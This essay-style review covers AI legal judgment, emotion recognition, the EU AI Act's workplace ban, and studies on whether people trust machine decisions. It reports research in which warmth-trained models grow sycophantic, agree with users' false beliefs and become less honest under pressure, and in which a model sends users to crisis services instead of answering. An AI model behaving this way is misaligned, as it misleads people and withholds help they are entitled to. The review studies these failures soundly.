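A formalist can argue that juries tend to award too much for injuries that are hard to value, and that anyone who dislikes the limit should ask the legislature to repeal it. People can also challenge the limit in court. In 2019, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit because it violated the right to a jury trial. That decision helped every later plaintiff, whereas a judge who quietly avoids the limit helps only one. But the ruling came too late for people whose cases had already ended, and someone first had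 to recognise that the limit was objectionable.

A realist would give Parker the money now. This is kinder to her, but the driver would have to pay about half of the $750,000 himself. In some versions he is the more sympathetic of the two, and a judge who pictured his situation as vividly as her injuries might hesitate. If each judge makes a private choice, one person could receive $250,000 and another with identical injuries $750,000, depending on who hears their cases.

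The two judges who cited public policy had the best answer to both problems. They openly departed from the ordinary rule, for a reason an appeal court could examine and apply to other people. Judges who reverse a conviction out of sympathy but write only about precedent offer no such reason. Posner and Saran worry that an AI trained to match human judges would have to copy this concealment, and they doubt that a democracy would accept it. If the law gave a model the power to show mercy, developers could instead train it to state its reasons.

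It is uncertain whether current models could use such a power well. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o read Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), a story about trapped explorers who kill and eat a companion to survive. Five fictional judges disagree about whether to uphold the survivors' murder convictions. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the case itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When deciding as a realist, it gave moral and practical arguments for the existing rule.

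That may have been the right decision in Horvat's case. The same strictness would be more worrying in the case of Ruth, the tenant who missed a deadline while her child was dying. A model that followed the housing office's rules as strictly as GPT-5 followed Wyoming's would evict her unless the rules included an exception.

### Why emotional wording can still matter

Sympathy's lack of effect on GPT-4o can be reconciled with the finding that emotional wording changes language models' moral ratings, because that effect was much weaker in more capable models and the tasks were very different. A model rating a short description of someone's behaviour has no rule to apply, and a phrase such as "feeling remorse" makes up much of the text. In the war crimes appeal, the facts about Horvat's character were a small part of a long file and irrelevant to the legal question. The prompt also told the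 model to act as an appeals judge, which probably encouraged it to set those facts aside.

A yes-or-no decision can also hide a small influence that a rating would reveal. Suppose sympathy divides the odds of upholding a conviction by 2.7. An undecided model's chance of upholding would fall from 50 to 27 per cent. A model that was 99 per cent likely to uphold would still be about 97 per cent likely to, and all 25 runs would uphold the conviction about half the time. GPT-4o's decisions did vary when the precedent supported reversal, and it was still no more lenient to Horvat, so this effect cannot explain all of its results. But when newer models responded to the defendant's character, they did so mostly in those less certain cases.

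A model that ignores sympathy when it interprets a law might respond to it when choosing a sentence. The law often allows a wide range of sentences, and remorse may be a legitimate reason for leniency. Before using a model for sentencing, a court would need to test it on sentencing decisions as well as on legal questions with one correct answer.

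## Whether reading and showing emotion makes AI more reliable

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to arrange brain scans. Omar has had double vision for a week, and his doctor wants him to have a scan, which means lying in a narrow tube. He types, "I'll leave it, thanks. I'm sure it's nothing." The assistant cancels the appointment and records that he declined. But Omar once got stuck in a lift and is terrified of the tube. If the assistant had known this, it could have offered him a sedative or a wider scanner, and he would have agreed.

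The assistant followed the sensible rule that adults may refuse medical tests, but it didn't know why Omar was refusing. The Andersons' program MedEthEx would also need to know why to decide whether to challenge his refusal. An assistant with no feelings could find out by asking everyone who refuses whether anything about the scan worries them. But some frightened people would say they were just busy, and the assistant would then have to notice their fear from other clues.

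An assistant could also suspect fear where there is none. If 20 of every 100 refusals come from fear, it might detect 12 of them and wrongly suspect fear in 8 of the other 80. A gentle question would take those 8 people a few seconds to answer, but advising the doctor to disregard their refusals would undermine them when they knew what they wanted.

### How well models understand emotion

Psychologists measure people's understanding of emotion with tests that have right and wrong answers. One question is what Alfonso is most likely to feel when his unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the correct answer is relief. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They compared the models' average scores with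 those of the people who took each test when psychologists first tried it out.

| Test | What the test-taker has to choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a situation would cause, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions a character is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| GECo, regulation | Helpful ways to think about one's own bad day at work | 86% | 56% |
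| GECo, management | How to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81 per cent and the people 56 per cent. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76 per cent. The questions for three of the tests are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. But the models also did well on the GECo regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

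ChatGPT-4 could also write new versions of the tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult as the originals on average. However, some of the new versions differed a lot in difficulty from the originals. People scored 93 per cent on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69 per cent on the original.

These tests describe the situation and offer a short list of answers, and Omar's assistant had neither. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested something closer to his case. They wrote 480 questions in English and Chinese and gave them to nine models. All nine were worse at recognising hidden emotions than open ones in both languages, though the gap was smaller in Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60 per cent of the emotions people showed openly but only 32 per cent of those they hid. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best English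 score for hidden emotions, at 38 per cent.

Some of the official answers are debatable. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks for specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the official answer was "aversion" or "dissatisfaction". Many people would probably feel both. The scores also don't show whether people would do better. Still, such a large and consistent drop suggests that the high scores on the older tests exaggerate how well these models would have understood Omar.

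### Missed cues in everyday dilemmas

A model might understand emotions when asked about them but overlook them when judging who is in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 stories from the Reddit forum that Saim and Jiang later used, and asked each model who was to blame and why. They then trained software to detect six themes in the explanations, including fairness, harm and feelings. Relative to how often each theme came up in the stories, the models used feelings least. The models also mentioned feelings less than the forum's users did, and tended to mention fairness more.

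In one story, an 18-year-old with social anxiety is too embarrassed to buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, so she asks her sister to go into the shop for her. The sister refuses, saying that she needs to learn to talk to people. The most popular comment on Reddit condemned the sister because this was no time for a lesson in confidence. Most of the models' explanations weighed her anxiety against the value of facing it, as if this were an ordinary purchase, and Claude Haiku's described the refusal as caring. None of the explanations mentioned that the 18-year-old might be frightened of being pregnant.

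The models had identified the anxiety, which the story stated, but missed a fear that readers had to infer from what she was buying. An assistant could make the same mistake with Omar by treating his message as a scheduling preference.

The study doesn't show that paying more attention to feelings would have improved the verdicts. The forum's users aren't an authority on ethics, and the more models agreed that someone was or wasn't to blame, the more users tended to agree as well. The study also used models that are now very old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models with about 7 billion parameters.

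### Training models to be warm

Developers often want assistants to sound caring. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite every ChatGPT reply in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. People who compared replies from before and after training confirmed that the models had become warmer.

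The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with definite answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than the average for any of the four subjects and presumably describe the worst conditions.

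The gap grew when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and tells them they are right.

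Such agreement could be dangerous in a hospital. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a myth, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response".

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which got worse on one of them. The warm models' replies were shorter, but controlling for length barely changed the result.

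Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from people, who often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If warm language and agreement usually occur together in human writing, training a model to produce one may also make it produce the other.

An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), used the cold control on only two models. Changing "makes" to "can" in the title was sensible, because a later experiment has cast doubt on how much of the loss of reliability comes from warmth.

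### A comparison with neutral training

Cold training is an imperfect control because learning to be direct and concise might improve accuracy, which would hide damage from the extra training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore added a neutral version. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on either ChatGPT's original replies (the neutral version) or warm rewrites of them. The table shows how far accuracy fell on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, averaged across the three models.

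| Questions | Fall after neutral training | Fall after warm training |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7 points | 6 points |
| General knowledge | 7 points | 7 points |
| Medicine | 5 points | 5 points |

On these averages, warmth did no extra harm. On general knowledge, though, Llama and Qwen did 4 points worse with warm training than with neutral training, while DeepSeek did 9 points better. Shi and colleagues think most of the damage came from a mismatch between long, casual conversations and tests made up of single questions.

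That can't easily explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations did so little damage. One possible reason is that Shi's neutral replies were ChatGPT's originals, while GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones and may have improved them. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, and only small models. Settling the matter would require having the same model rewrite the same replies in a neutral and a warm style, then training large models on each set.

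The experiment also provides little evidence about whether warmth makes models more likely to agree with users. All three models sided with the user more than 93 per cent of the time on Shi's sycophancy test before any training, which left little room for an increase.

Some of Shi's other results are evidence against using a warm tone for everything. The team built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. They made one version in which every reply was warm and another in which the tone depended on the situation: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong, and warm for emotional support. They then measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted beliefs it had indicated when it was not under pressure.

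| Model | Honesty before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Constant warmth made all three models less honest, and matching the tone to the subject was better in every case. The test had only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Instructions had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini. Telling it to be warm at all times reduced its accuracy on general knowledge from 73 to 62 per cent. It scored highest when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. So developers can probably make an assistant both kind and accurate, but making it equally warm about everything is a poor way to do it.

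### Understanding emotion without showing it

Understanding emotion and showing it are separate abilities. When Lv and colleagues compared the nine models' replies in emotional conversations, GPT-5 ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English, although its scores for recognising and reasoning about emotion were among the best. Kimi K2 ranked first in English, although its recognition and reasoning scores were much lower. One user described cooking an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, explained why that hurt. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and gave her a list of options.

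These rankings show which replies the judges preferred, not which would have helped the woman more. *HEART* (2026), another comparison of emotional support from people and models, has a similar limit. It reports that some models now seem more empathetic than the average person, but that people adapt better to the situation.

The same separation exists in people. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports an experiment with 968 participants in which self-rated empathy explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in how empathetically people wrote. Language models scored the writing, so the figure depends on the accuracy of their scores.

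Most of the evidence that emotion makes AI less reliable concerns showing emotion. Constant warmth seems to make models less honest and more agreeable, which fits the finding that activating a "loving" emotion vector made Claude more sycophantic. The evidence that understanding emotion improves decisions is less direct, because none of these experiments improved a model's understanding while keeping its tone the same. It comes mainly from examples like Omar's, where someone's feelings are among the relevant facts.

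Noticing an emotion can make an answer worse. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary questions. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. Most of the models that Lv and colleagues tested detected distress but misjudged how much it mattered when a user showed conflicting signs. Several gave a higher risk rating to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday.

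The most sympathetic reply to Omar, "I completely understand. You know your own body best," might be the worst. It would be better for the assistant to ask what puts him off, tell him plainly that double vision can be serious, and mention the sedative. Researchers could test this by telling only some assistants about patients' fears, and making half of each group warm and half neutral. They could then count how many patients got the scan they needed, and how many felt pressured into one they didn't want.

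### Emotion in faces and voices

Omar's assistant had only his words. A hospital might add a camera, hoping that software could detect fear in his face. Schlegel and colleagues write that automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text now matches human accuracy. But researchers usually measure accuracy against labels that other people have given. If people wrongly label a scowling man as angry, software that gives him the same label will be counted as correct.

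*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, disputes the common assumption that facial movements readily reveal what someone feels. People in the same emotional state move their faces differently, the same movement can accompany different emotions, and customs for expressing emotion vary between cultures. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), the reviewers accept that software may detect facial movements but not that it detects their psychological meaning.

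Barrett estimates that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry. In a hypothetical office, somebody is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments. If people scowl in 30 per cent of the angry moments, and in 5 per cent of the others because they are concentrating or have a headache, there will be 30 angry scowls and 45 with other causes. If software spotted every scowl and reported anger each time, 60 per cent of its reports would be wrong, and it would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments.

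Later work supports the objection. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a study in which professional actors used a variety of facial expressions to portray the same emotion, and similar expressions did not reliably go with one emotion. Actors choose their expressions for an audience, so one might expect them to be easier to read than ordinary people. However, an article on Pocket notes that some experts still think people everywhere smile when happy and scowl when angry, citing hundreds of studies.

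Even if those experts are right about typical expressions, knowing the typical pattern isn't enough to make a decision about one person. Omar might smile politely while he refuses. Voices are ambiguous too, since someone may speak loudly because they are angry or because the phone line is bad. Software, like a friend, would have a much better chance of understanding Omar if it also knew about the lift and the narrow tube.

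This weakens McCallum's suggestion that AI judges could use face recognition to help decide whether witnesses are credible. Human judges and jurors have the same problem when they look for remorse in a defendant's face. An AI judge could avoid it by reading a transcript, but would make it worse by attaching a precise-looking score to an unreliable guess about remorse.

### The European Union's ban

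The European Union's AI Act restricts this technology partly for the reasons Barrett gives. Its preamble, as quoted by Technology's Legal Edge (2025), says that emotional expression varies "considerably across cultures and situations", and even within one person. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, breaking it can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

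The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban:

- It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not from written text.
- It includes job interviews and admissions to schools and universities.
- The medical exception covers therapeutic devices, but not general monitoring of employees for stress or burnout.
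- The safety exception is for protecting life and health, and not for preventing theft or fraud.
- Detecting pain or tiredness doesn't count as inferring emotion, so a system may warn a pilot who is falling asleep.

Under the EU AI Act, software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that the employee is happy, as Biometric Update notes. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for emotion but not its staff's, according to the law firm CMS. Emotion recognition is generally legal outside workplaces and education, though the Act classes it as high-risk and regulates it more strictly than ordinary software.

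A hospital could therefore use a camera to look for fear in Omar's face, because he is a patient and not an employee. The ban also wouldn't stop an assistant from inferring his fear from his messages, or an employer from using a language model to look for resentment in workers' emails. The Future of Privacy Forum says that the main reason for the ban is the power that employers and schools have over people. Excluding text would make sense if the only problem were that faces are unreliable, but it doesn't address this power, because a worker has as much to fear from a boss who reads their feelings correctly in an email as from one who misreads their face.

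## Whether people trust decisions made without feeling

Sir Geoffrey Vos predicted that people would never accept emotional decisions from machines. Psychologists can test such predictions by describing the same decision to everyone but telling some people that a human made it and others that a machine did. Bigman and Gray (2018) did this with driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Their participants, a few hundred Americans and Canadians in most of the experiments, rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for the person or machine to decide.

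In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy named Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
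| Drone strike on a terrorist (average of a success and a failure) | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Surgery, and Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, and Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People objected to HealthComp even when it made the same choice as the doctor and Jason recovered, so fear of a bad result can't fully explain their objection.

### Whether the lack of feeling is the reason

Bigman and Gray thought people objected because machines seem unable to think or feel fully. They asked participants how much each decision-maker could think, such as by planning, and how much it could feel emotions such as fear and compassion. In the parole experiment, the human committee scored 3.88 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling, while the computer scored 2.73 and 1.20.

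They then estimated how much of the gap in acceptance went along with each of these differences. In the parole experiment, thinking accounted for about half the gap and feeling for about a tenth. In one drone experiment, which told participants that the machine totally lacked compassion, thinking accounted for about a sixth and feeling for two-thirds. When Jason recovered, feeling made no significant contribution. The importance of feeling varied a lot, and this kind of analysis can't show what caused what, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding on parole may rate its mind lower for that reason.

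Bigman and Gray ran a better test by varying how much the machine seemed to feel. Some people heard HealthComp say in an expressive voice that it could experience emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive voice raised the rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29). Most listeners evidently didn't believe the machine felt much, and Bigman and Gray suggest that some found an emotional machine unnerving. People did accept a human officer's decision about a drone strike more when the story said he had a strong capacity for feeling (3.24 against 2.76).

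Competence made a larger difference, but only when people could compare the doctor with the machine. When Dr Jones and HealthComp both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. But when each participant rated only one of them, participants rated the machine with a 95 per cent success rate no higher than the doctor with a 75 per cent rate. In another experiment, 64 of 100 people wanted the doctor to decide with the machine's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the machine alone.

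People may also object to the principles they expect a machine to follow. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect AI advisers to favour sacrificing one person for several, and that they have less trust in advisers who do. According to Digital Journal, even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the adviser in future. This could explain why people objected to HealthComp after a successful operation, because a good result for Jason is little evidence of what the machine would do to the next patient. Researchers could test this by telling participants exactly which principles the machine follows.

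### Algorithms that seem to understand emotion

Outside life-and-death cases, people's trust in algorithms depends on the kind of task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports an experiment with online adverts for advice. For financial advice, 1.8 per cent of people clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6 per cent when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 per cent. Clicking on an advert is a weak sign of trust, but the difference fits the paper's other experiments, in which people relied less on algorithms for tasks that seemed subjective.

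In one of those experiments, Castelo and colleagues asked all participants to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. They told some that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Participants who thought feelings drove prices relied on the algorithm about half as much as the others (0.22 against 0.41 on the researchers' measure). The gap almost disappeared (0.36 against 0.40) among people who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

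Those participants read about what algorithms can do, whereas HealthComp claimed to have feelings. People may find it easier to believe that a machine understands emotion than that it has any, and understanding may be enough for predicting share prices. The two experiments can't prove this because they differ in too many other ways, such as the stakes. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people generally trusted a warm chatbot more in minor moral situations. In serious ones, however, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more capacity for emotion, so a caring tone may not help much when someone's life is at risk.

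### Moral advice from a hidden source

People can read a language model's reasons, which Bigman and Gray's participants couldn't do with HealthComp. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas without being told that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

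GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its advantage. Similar doubts apply to an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). People in that experiment preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning to that of undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to style. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more basic objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He said that a casual reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that this doesn't make the answer worse.

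Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the problem of style by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. They divided 642 people into three groups:

- The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27 per cent of the time.
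- The second group read both pieces of advice, with the sources labelled, and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 47 per cent of the time.
- The third group did the same without labels, and chose GPT-4's 54 per cent of the time.

Reading the advice seems to have overcome much of the reluctance, but the first two groups answered different questions. Someone can find a machine's advice more useful and still want to hear it from a person. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the label, which lowered GPT-4's figure by about 7 percentage points.

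In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the labelled advice were less keen on the AI than people who hadn't. These were less emotional dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. In these cases, at least, people seem to have wanted a more direct answer from the AI.

### The same comfort from a person or a machine

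People who want comfort tend to value a reply more when they believe a human wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People found the replies attributed to humans more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The benefit shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

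A machine wrote all the text in these studies, so they can't show whether people would have preferred a real person's words. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both the author and the label. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated it from 1 to 5.

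| Actual author | Author named on the label | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Doctor | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Doctor | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Labeling an answer as a doctor's raised trust by 0.36 points regardless of who wrote it, while answers ChatGPT wrote scored 0.82 points higher than doctors' answers regardless of the label. So participants trusted ChatGPT's answers more than the doctors' even when they knew a chatbot had written them. The doctors' answers, written on a public forum, seemed much more rushed, and a doctor with more time might have done better. The researchers also excluded many people who failed their checks, leaving 978 who thought they were reading a doctor and only 476 who thought they were reading a chatbot. If the exclusions caused this imbalance, the two groups may have differed in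 other ways, which would weaken the comparison of labels.

People don't necessarily choose the source whose replies they rate more highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined situations such as a father's sudden death and chose whether a human or an AI would comfort them in each. In the first three studies they chose the human 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. On a seven-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher in the second study, where undergraduates wrote the human replies, and 0.18 points higher in the third, where the human writers included trained crisis responders.

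One explanation for these results is that people value a comforting message both for its content and as evidence that somebody cares. "Double vision can be serious" is just as true if a machine writes it, but "I've been thinking about you all day" is partly a claim about the writer, and it is false if the writer is a program that did no such thing. It is therefore reasonable for people to value the second message less when they learn its source. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mostly for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as this explanation predicts.

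It doesn't explain everything, however. Wenger's undergraduates wrote to imaginary people, so their replies were poor evidence that anyone cared about the participant. Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though they knew which replies came from the AI. They may have judged effort by the quality of the writing, and chosen humans because they generally believed comfort should come from a person. The preference for humans was also fairly weak, since people in the first two studies still chose the AI more than 40 per cent of the time.

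The distinction between helping and caring also affects when it is acceptable to hide that an AI wrote something. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people read an AI's arguments before revealing who wrote them, though they recognise the danger of manipulation. A short delay seems fairly harmless for an argument, which readers can partly check for themselves. It would be worse for a message of sympathy, because the reader might take comfort from believing that a person wrote it.

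### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust an adviser when they are willing to rely on it. The adviser is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance because its advice is usually good and it is honest about what it doesn't know. When Dillion's participants rated GPT-4o's advice as "trustworthy", they were reporting their own trust in it. Cheung and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o were biased towards inaction in dilemmas. Dolan reports that these dilemmas included whether to expose unethical practices. A reader can't detect such a bias from one well-written answer. *Discerning What Matters*, a 2025 paper on moral competence in language models, cites research suggesting that models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them consistently.

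Unreliable advice can still influence people, as the title of *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* indicates. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes experiments on financial advice in which people were more likely to listen to their partner than to an AI. The feeling that the adviser cared about their finances mattered most, ahead of the adviser's ability to analyse data. However, a loving partner may know nothing about investments, and a program can sound loving without caring or understanding investments.

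Suppose a plain-spoken adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a warm one 70 per cent, and people deciding alone 60 per cent. If people follow the plain adviser in half of all cases and decide alone in the rest, they will be right 75 per cent of the time (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60). If they trust the warm adviser more and follow it in nine cases out of ten, they will be right only 69 per cent of the time (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60), so warmth will have increased their trust but made their decisions worse. This could happen because training models to be warm can make them less accurate. But distrusting an accurate adviser can also make decisions worse. If people followed the plain adviser in only a fifth of cases, they would be right 66 per cent of the time and would do better with the warm one.

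To find out which of these is happening, researchers would have to measure how often people follow advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Ratings are a poor substitute because they don't always match what people do. In experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni at Georgia Tech, people rated humanlike AI more highly but were more likely to obey AI that sounded robotic. Most of the other experiments also involved imaginary situations or a single short exchange, so they can't show how people's trust would change after months of good or bad advice.

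Ruth might trust the housing office more if its eviction letter were kind than if it were cold. But to judge whether the office deserved her trust, she would need to know how it had weighed her child's death and whether she could appeal to someone who could change the decision.
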